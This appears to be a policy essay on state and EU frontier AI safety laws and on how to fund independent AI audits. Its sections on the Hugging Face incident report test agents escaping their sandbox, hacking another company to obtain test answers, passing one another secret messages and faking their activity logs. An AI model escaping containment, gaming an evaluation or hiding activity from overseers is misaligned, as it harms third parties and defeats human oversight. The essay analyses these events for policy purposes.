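| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

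Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring California's and New York's. Much of the wording is identical, but the differences could matter to outsiders. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, words that California's law lacks. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider new reporting or publication requirements. If frameworks are vague, New York can demand more without passing a new law.

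Large developers must also file a statement with the New York office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. Illinois plans a similar list. California has none, so its residents have to work out for themselves which companies must publish a framework.

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version that predates final passage, requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to compare every developer's claims about the same danger. Illinois also adds a yearly outside audit.

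In both states, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves it more room to argue that it was still investigating.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office their full frameworks and a risk report on each model, but they publish summaries only so far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials therefore see much more than Californian officials do, though the public may see less than it does in California.

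The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect, and models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum penalties are much larger in Europe than in California. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum is €300 million, or 3 percent. In California, a company with just over $500 million in revenue risks about 0.2 percent of it for each violation, and the share shrinks as the company grows. California's civil penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates the state's Act but doesn't face those penalties.

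### An attack below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing that August, reports that the models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the system separating it from the internet. They then identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the test answers and broke into parts of its live infrastructure to get them. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13.

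People who argued for the Act had this kind of event in mind. But at the August 10 hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly falls outside three of them. The categories for stolen model weights and loss of control require death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. The category for catastrophic harm covers autonomous cyberattacks, but only those on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

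The remaining category, which is harder to dismiss, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published an account of the attack. According to Mission Local, the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

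OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, and faking logs is a different behaviour, so the exception arguably doesn't apply. The developer is the first to judge whether the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The two organisations published their findings after Snow testified. The Assembly's paper summarised the reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, which may show how easily people overlook the deception category.

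A reporting duty might not have made the attack public any sooner. OpenAI announced it on July 21, twelve days after the recorded actions began and within California's deadline, and a report to the state would have been confidential. The victim, Hugging Face, did not need the state to tell it about the break-in either, because, as KQED reported, it detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

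The stronger case for a lower threshold is an incident that nobody announced. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to autonomous agents that had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover that incident either, according to Mission Local. Officials received no warning under the Act in the months between, when they might have asked what else was going wrong.

The Code of Practice handles such cases better. It has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including cyberattacks, which must be reported within five days whether or not anyone has died. California could add a similar category. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", but a rule about attacks by a developer's own models would leave out most ordinary breaches.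 Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported in August that even OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the law.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported on October 2 that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after an investigation opened in September. Bonta sued the company on November 16. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) and Holtzclaw's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026) both describe a complaint about inadequate safeguards.

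SB 53 alone would be a poor basis for that complaint, because it does not require safeguards to be adequate. To win a penalty under it, Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public or failed to make a required filing. The more specific OpenAI's framework is, the easier that would be.

### What companies have published

The number of published frameworks shows little about the law's effect because, as the Act's preamble acknowledges, the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published a framework for it shortly before the Act took effect, separate from its existing safety policy. Readers could not easily download the document or copy text from it, a small example of why Illinois wants its summaries to be machine-readable.

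It is also unclear how well companies are keeping their promises. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her complaint was about missing evidence and doesn't prove violations, but she was well placed to get that evidence, and the law had been in effect for seven months.

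There is better evidence about how specific the documents are. In the summer of 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers still found some frameworks without quantitative thresholds. Specific documents can also be wrong. METR found that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, including training data, compute, risks and effects on users. In the December 2025 edition, the average fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The fall partly reflects new indicators and newly added companies. The edition came out just before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for the law but can't measure its results. The index found developers most secretive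 about training data, training compute and what happens after release. SB 53's transparency report doesn't require them to disclose any of these, so the law will probably do little to raise later scores.

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 follow-up to the California report presents SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Ziosi and the other contributors list basic choices the state still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. They also want California to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, which, on the evidence of the summer, is not yet happening.

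### The lesson of the restaurant grades

People who favour disclosure laws often cite the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing grade cards based on its inspectors' scores. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after the hygiene grade cards appeared, and that their revenue became more sensitive to hygiene. They also estimated that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

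In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result with more hospital data and new records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. The end of such an outbreak can be mistaken for an effect of the grades. If admissions normally run at 100 a month and the outbreak raises them to 125, the return to normal looks like a 20 percent improvement.

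To check, they applied the same method to other Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, and found the same "effect". This is strong evidence that the original estimate reflected the end of the outbreak, so the health benefit of the grades should be considered unproven.

The reanalysis doesn't show that restaurants ignored the grades. Scores did go up, perhaps because kitchens became cleaner or because inspectors became reluctant to give an 89 once one more point meant an A. Any law that attaches consequences to a published score gives people a reason to raise the score itself as well as to improve what it measures.

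AI disclosure starts from a weaker position than the restaurant grades did. An independent inspector graded each restaurant on a countywide scale, and diners saw the grade at the door just before deciding whether to go in. AI developers write their own frameworks, choose their own thresholds and publish the results in long technical documents, so readers can't tell from two of these documents which company would have earned the better grade.

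AI also differs from restaurants in who is at risk. Diners who ignore a C may get ill, so they have a reason to look. A business that buys access to an AI model bears little of the risk that the model will attack somebody else, so customers will put less pressure on developers than diners put on restaurants. Potential victims may have no influence either. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. The pressure has to come from people who can act on behalf of potential victims, such as regulators, courts, insurers, journalists and the developers' own staff. Disclosure is most likely to change a developer's behaviour when it gives one of these people a specific claim to check and a penalty or contract to enforce if the claim is false.

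### Will developers promise less?

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking the promises in its own framework, which gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep those promises few and vague. Suppose one developer promises to commission outside tests before every release, and another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both release a model without outside tests, only the first has broken the law. Over a few rounds of annual updates, the first developer may well copy the second's wording, and the frameworks would become boilerplate.

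A developer could also write a modest framework for the state and a more ambitious voluntary policy for everyone else. The Act partly addresses this, because its ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk would still apply if the company falsely claimed to be following the voluntary policy. But the ban would not stop a company from openly dropping a voluntary commitment.

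Defenders of the law reasonably reply that the alternatives are worse or not yet available. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. A rule that set one test for dangerous hacking in 2025 would probably have been useless by summer 2026. Letting companies write the details keeps the rules current, and requiring companies to publish those details at least lets outsiders see which ones have written very little.

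Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* goes further, arguing that annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports create a continuous feedback loop and a duty of care that courts can evaluate. But the feedback loop depends on what companies report, and the incident threshold excluded the most serious known incident of the law's first year. The duty of care is also weaker than the term suggests, because the Act mostly holds companies to commitments they chose to make.

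The incentive to promise less is the most serious objection, and more publication alone won't remove it, so somebody has to set a minimum. New York could use its rulemaking power to specify what describing a threshold "in detail" means, for example by requiring a number, the test that produces it and the name of the official who decides. Developers would probably publish a single framework for the whole country, so California's readers would benefit too. California may also act itself. On December 7, 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) endorses it and expects it to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been, provided that legislators fix the bill's technical problems.

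The cost of compliance is a weaker objection, at least for the large developers that have the main duties, because the Act lets them reuse documents that most of them had already written.

In *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), Engine worries more about the startups that build products on the largest models. The Act places no disclosure duties on a startup that only uses such a model. Its definition of a frontier developer also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model should fall outside it. Large developers could still pass some of the burden on to startups through higher prices or stricter contracts. A few published documents a year are unlikely to add much to either. The cost would grow if states began to demand different documents, which is one reason the three laws share so much of their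 wording.

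## What goes wrong when a firm pays its own auditor?

Auditors in most industries work under an auditee-pays model, in which the audited firm chooses its auditor and pays the fee. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client. One that hides it may lose its licence or its good name if somebody finds out. A small model compares the two risks. Leniency pays the auditor when

p × F > q × L

Here p is the chance of losing the client by being strict, F is the value of the client's future fees, q is the chance of being caught after a lenient report, and L is the resulting penalty, including lawsuits and lost business.

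In a hypothetical example, a client pays $2 million a year and would stay for five years if not for a critical report, so the account is worth $10 million (F). A critical report carries a 40 percent chance of losing the client, so it costs the auditor $4 million on average. A lenient report carries a 5 percent chance of a $50 million penalty, so it costs $2.5 million on average. The auditor therefore loses less by being lenient, even though the penalty is five times the value of the account.

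If a regulator assigns the auditor and fixes the fee, the client can't dismiss the auditor, so p falls to zero. The auditor then gains nothing from leniency and still risks the penalty. The client could still offer a bribe, but it would have to exceed $2.5 million. If better checking raised the chance of discovery to 20 percent, the bribe would have to exceed $10 million. Checking that thorough would also keep the original auditor honest, because the expected penalty of $10 million is more than the $4 million it risks by being strict.

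Changing who pays the auditor would do much less if the client still picked the auditor. Even if a common fund paid the bill, auditors known to be lenient would still get more work.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factory pollution audits in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants with high pollution potential. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state's pollution regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind, cost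 about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

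- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

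Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old rules without warning the auditors. About 44 percent of the colleges' readings were over the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only about 15 percent over it. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings.

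Under the new rules, the gap between the auditors' figures and the back-checks shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more violations where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the change. Most of the auditors' bias responded to incentives, which is encouraging because some researchers have argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

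Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or loss of utilities in over 70 percent of cases, while plants slightly over the limit seldom faced either.

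The pollution result is less secure than the honesty result because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. The reduction also depended on a regulator willing to cut off a factory's electricity. Plants would have had much less reason to clean up if nobody had acted on the accurate audits.

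### Which part of the package worked?

This experiment can't show what pooled payment would do by itself, although people who want to change how auditors are paid often cite it. Every plant under the new rules had an auditor who was randomly assigned, paid from a pool and subject to back-checks, and the sample was too small to test each change separately.

There are some clues about the individual parts of the new rules. When the accuracy bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported under these rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with the old rules, which suggests that the bonus made them more honest. But the researchers had not randomized its timing, so another change that year could have contributed. They doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without monitoring, since auditors could have pocketed the money or passed some of it back to the plants.

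Gujarat later adopted much of the package for the whole state. According to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations and supported the study, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors so that neither the auditors nor officials can influence the match. Plants still pay for their audits, but they can no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee.

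### Enron

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. At a February 2001 meeting about the account, Andersen estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and judged that it could manage the risks of Enron's business practices, according to documents that congressional investigators obtained, as reported by Fox News (2015). Andersen kept Enron as a client. That August, Enron whistleblower Sherron Watkins told Andersen officials of serious concerns about Enron's off-the-books deals. By the end of November, Enron's shares had fallen from a high of $90 to 26 cents.

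Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen looked the other way rather than upset a valuable client. The record of the meeting fits that reading, since Andersen considered the fees and the risks together. But it doesn't prove that the fees decided the matter, and one failure can't show how often auditors give in.

Enron is more useful as evidence about penalties. Andersen went out of business over the scandal, which put 28,000 people out of work, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Few penalties could be larger, but the prospect of this one didn't keep Andersen from the mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a strict auditor had a 50 percent chance of losing $100 million a year in fees for ten years. Being strict would have an expected cost of $500 million, so even a $5 billion penalty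 would deter leniency only if the auditor put the chance of discovery above 10 percent. The people who decide may also bear little of the penalty, since most of Andersen's employees had nothing to do with Enron.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit and created a board to oversee auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress did not require this, and American companies still choose and pay their auditors.

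### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of complex securities built from mortgages and other loans paid the agencies to rate them. Rating these securities, known as structured finance, brought in 53 percent of Moody's revenue in the first quarter of 2007, according to press reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service (2021). An issuer could also shop around for the agency that offered the best rating. The Research Service treats this as one possible cause of inflated ratings, along with others, such as the small number of agencies.

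Better evidence comes from comparisons that hold the agency or the borrower constant. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang, who compared two teams at one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. The incentive model predicts both results, and honest mistakes about the housing market would not easily explain them.

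In May 2010 the US Senate passed a proposal, championed by Senator Al Franken, to stop issuers from choosing which credit rating agency rated them. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) describes a system in which an issuer would have asked a new board for a rating, and the board would have picked a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation, without considering the issuer's preference. Investors' representatives would have held at least half the board's seats. The board would have evaluated each agency every year and could have given more work to those with better records. Issuers could still have bought extra ratings from agencies of their choice.

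As passed, the Dodd-Frank Act directed the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system, but left it considerable discretion. In December 2012 SEC staff asked for more research, as Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported. The SEC held a roundtable in May 2013 but never set up the system.

Some of the SEC's questions would apply to any assignment scheme. It asked whether issuers chose agencies for their technical competence or for their generous ratings, and whether agencies guaranteed a share of the work would still compete on quality. It also asked whether investors would treat the assigned ratings as government-backed. The choice of agencies was narrow, because three had produced about 94 percent of the outstanding structured-finance ratings.

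### When client-paid audits still work

Defenders of letting firms pay their own auditors can point out that the practice is almost universal. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly, and investors rely every day on company accounts checked this way. A client often wants an auditor whom other people trust, because a clean report from a notoriously lenient auditor does little to reassure them. Lawsuits and professional regulators also make leniency riskier for auditors. These pressures increase q or L in the model.

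In a study of Gujarat's audit market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even though the market overall was corrupt. Brundage and colleagues (2026) cite research on financial auditing in which results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. They also cite work suggesting that client-paid audits may improve when the terms are public and the auditor follows industry standards.

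The main experiment offers further evidence, which the researchers call tentative, that a real chance of being checked can improve client-paid audits. After the colleges began visiting plants under the old rules, audit firms that had recently had a reading checked reported more accurately at other such plants, even though those plants still chose and paid their auditors.

Letting clients keep the same auditor also has benefits. A financial auditor needs time to learn a large company's books, and randomly assigning a new auditor every year would waste that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

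An auditor's reputation, like a developer's, protects the public only if mistakes come to light reasonably soon. The big rating agencies had famous names to protect before 2008, but investors learned how poor many of the ratings were only after buying the securities. The case for client-paid audits is therefore stronger where somebody regularly repeats the auditor's work than where mistakes may stay hidden for years.

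### Why AI auditing is more exposed

AI auditing currently looks more like the weak case. A college could measure a factory's waste water again ten days after the auditor did, but an outsider usually can't repeat a test that relied on confidential access to a model. The developer may also have changed the model since the test. If an auditor wrongly approves safeguards against a rare catastrophe, there may be no visible sign of the mistake for years.

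AI auditors also have few potential clients. Other professions often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client supplies more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client needs at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10. California's compute threshold may not cover that many developers, and no auditor is likely to work for all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work. A higher limit would be easier to meet, but it would let an auditor depend so heavily on one client that losing it could cripple the auditor.

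Developers control access as well as fees. Most outside evaluation is voluntary and done under individually negotiated contracts that may restrict what the evaluator can publish. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer can still lose the chance to examine its next model, so F in the incentive model is not zero even for a charity. Evaluators sometimes publish unwelcome findings, as METR did about Anthropic's February risk report, but readers can't see the criticisms that other evaluators softened or left out to protect their access. Paying evaluators from a pooled fund would not solve this unless developers also had to give them access.

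Individual assessors can have conflicts of their own. Many AI experts used to work for developers and still hold shares in them, which they may be unable to sell while the company is private. If an assessor held $2 million in a developer's shares and a critical report cut their value by 5 percent, the assessor would lose $100,000, whoever paid for the audit. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have evaluated. Neither they nor Brundage and colleagues identify an AI assessor who changed a finding for such a reason, so the concern rests on incentives and on experience in other industries.

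Banning everyone with a connection to a developer would leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, they would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical question with someone else leading the audit. That seems a sensible compromise for former employees, but it does little about an assessor who hopes to be hired by a developer next year and has nothing yet to disclose.

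## Who else could pay for AI audits?

AI evaluators currently rely on donations, government money, contracts with developers and free use of the models they test. The mix varies by organisation, and several already refuse or limit payments from developers.

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk report, takes no payment from AI companies. Its 2024 tax return, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows $13.6 million in revenue, almost all from donations, and $8.2 million in spending. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes its first institutional-scale funding, which came through an initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, and the EU's AI Office pays METR a small amount for technical advice. METR ended 2024 with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight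 months at that year's rate of spending.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 with $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to work on policy at OpenAI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. AVERI works on standards and policy and does not intend to become an audit firm (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026), though it plans a few pilot audits. It accepts credits from developers for using their models, but no cash (TBPN Digest, *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute*, 2026).

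AVERI takes donations from developers' current and former employees below executive level. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from developers' staff, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company.

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, used to rely on philanthropy, including the $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and raised money from investors. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It still evaluates models for frontier developers, but it now also builds tools for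 monitoring AI agents, which it will offer first to companies that build or use the most advanced agents. Apollo could therefore evaluate a company's models while selling it software, much as Arthur Andersen audited Enron while selling it consulting services. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, but the other two directors could presumably outvote that person.

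Under its policy in *We are committed to transparency*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI charges developers for consulting but caps income from for-profit developers at 10 percent of its revenue. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, though it signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing unreleased models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has far more money than any of these. DSIT, the British science and technology department, allotted it £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. Brundage and colleagues report that the institute has more than 100 technical staff.

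### The $400,000 in free credits

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August 2026. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts of what the agents had done and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read in a month, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they described these as often unreliable.

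OpenAI supplied the credits to run those agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they were worth about $400,000, or about 5 percent of METR's 2024 spending. OpenAI also provided the evidence and the model that investigators used to read it. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, adds that this model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

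OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation would cover, and the agreed scope left out earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

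METR protected itself by securing the right to describe the terms of the engagement and by stating at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without saying so. When the investigators complained of gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. The report's unflattering findings included about 700 agents joining an attack on another company.

METR wrote in a footnote that it relies on good working relationships with developers and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgment calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Access was a more serious dependence than computing, because METR could have bought $400,000 of computing from its reserves, but nobody could have bought the transcripts.

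A commenter on a forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The commenter wanted a law to require this after serious incidents if developers would not agree to it.

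Evaluators could at least disclose free credits as they would cash. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, does this in its *Financial Transparency*, which values free access from OpenAI at $120,000. If METR counted its $400,000 as income, the sum would equal about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue, well within a cap like FAR.AI's. But the $400,000 was for one investigation, and METR also uses free tokens for its other research. Outsiders would need a yearly total of free access from each developer to judge how much METR relies on them.

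### Six other ways to pay

The main alternatives differ in who controls the money and the work:

| Option | Who collects the money | Who selects the evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who can cut off the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled industry fund | An independent nonprofit | The fund | The fund, within the access developers allow | Any company that stops contributing |
| Statutory levy | A regulator | Whoever the law names | The law or the regulator | The legislature |
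| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Federal standards, at least in part | Developers that opt out, or Congress |
| Insurance | The insurer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer, for the losses it covers | A customer that drops the policy |
| Direct public funding | The government, through taxes | The government, usually its own staff | The public institute, within its official mission | The government or legislature |
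| Grants | A foundation or public agency | The funder | The grantee, within the funder's priorities | The funder |

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie's July 2025 plan for an AI Assessment Fund was inspired by German boiler inspectors. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV inspection system. But AI developers have less reason than factory owners did to set up strict inspections themselves, because an owner whose boiler exploded lost the factory, while an AI developer's accident may mostly harm other people.

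The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding companies together and provide the first money for a fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would decide who qualifies as an assessor, approve methods, and select and pay an assessor for each company. Assessors would rotate after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

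Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly data centres and chips. That is $500,000 for every $1 billion. They put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for their financial audits. AI spending has grown quickly since then, and a company that now spends $200 billion a year would owe $100 million.

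Evaluators spend very little by comparison. The smallest contribution in the 2025 range, $9.5 million, is more than METR spent in 2024. AVERI's target budget works out to about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, a ten-person audit team for each of twelve developers would cost about $56 million a year, excluding computing. A single company with $112 billion in capital spending would owe that much on its own. A tiny share of the industry's spending would pay for the audits even if they cost several times as much.

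The formula still needs work. The rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI, but the estimates use the companies' total capital spending. If half of a company's data centres served other purposes, its contribution would fall by half. Some developers also rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, so they may record little capital spending. A contribution based on all spending on AI computing, rented or owned, would be harder to avoid.

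Voluntary membership is a bigger weakness. A company could leave after a damaging report, and one that never joined would pay nothing while its competitors paid. If five companies contributed equally, the first departure would cut the fund's income by a fifth. Multi-year commitments would delay departures, but an assessor would still know that its findings could shrink the fund.

### Levies required by law

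A law could make the contributions compulsory. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is a partial precedent. Under it, the European Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines a yearly fee to recover the cost of supervising them. Each company's share depends largely on its number of users, and the fee cannot exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual net income.

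That is the same percentage as in the AI Assessment Fund, but here it is a ceiling based on profit. A platform with €10 billion in profit would pay at most €5 million, and one that reported a loss would pay nothing. An AI developer can spend billions on models for years before making a profit, so a levy with this ceiling could exempt some of the companies that most need an audit.

The fee also funds only the Commission's own supervision. The same act requires these platforms to undergo independent audits every year, but they hire and pay the auditors themselves, so the levy does not make the auditors more independent. Companies can also challenge such a charge in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with Meta and TikTok and annulled the decisions setting their fees, because the Commission had adopted its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the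 fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

Illinois made a similar choice in its 2026 law on frontier AI. Large developers share the cost of administering the law through pro rata fees, but these fees do not pay for the yearly audits.

Either system could be extended to audits, but the legislature would have to add their cost to the fee and let someone other than the developer choose the auditor. The few developers covered would each supply a large part of the money, as in a voluntary fund, but none could stop paying because it disliked a report. They could still lobby the legislature to cut the fee or spend it on something else, though they would have fewer chances to do so if the law set the fee for several years at a time.

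### A federal clearinghouse

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a national version of this separation in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Their clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to them.

They prefer accredited private auditors to a traditional regulator partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, weakened the expertise and independence of federal agencies. If private firms did the technical work, the government would need fewer experts of its own. But the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body with power over which auditors could work and where. An administration that wanted lenient audits could replace the people who ran it, so Congress would need to protect their appointments or publish a fixed rule for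 assigning auditors, such as a lottery.

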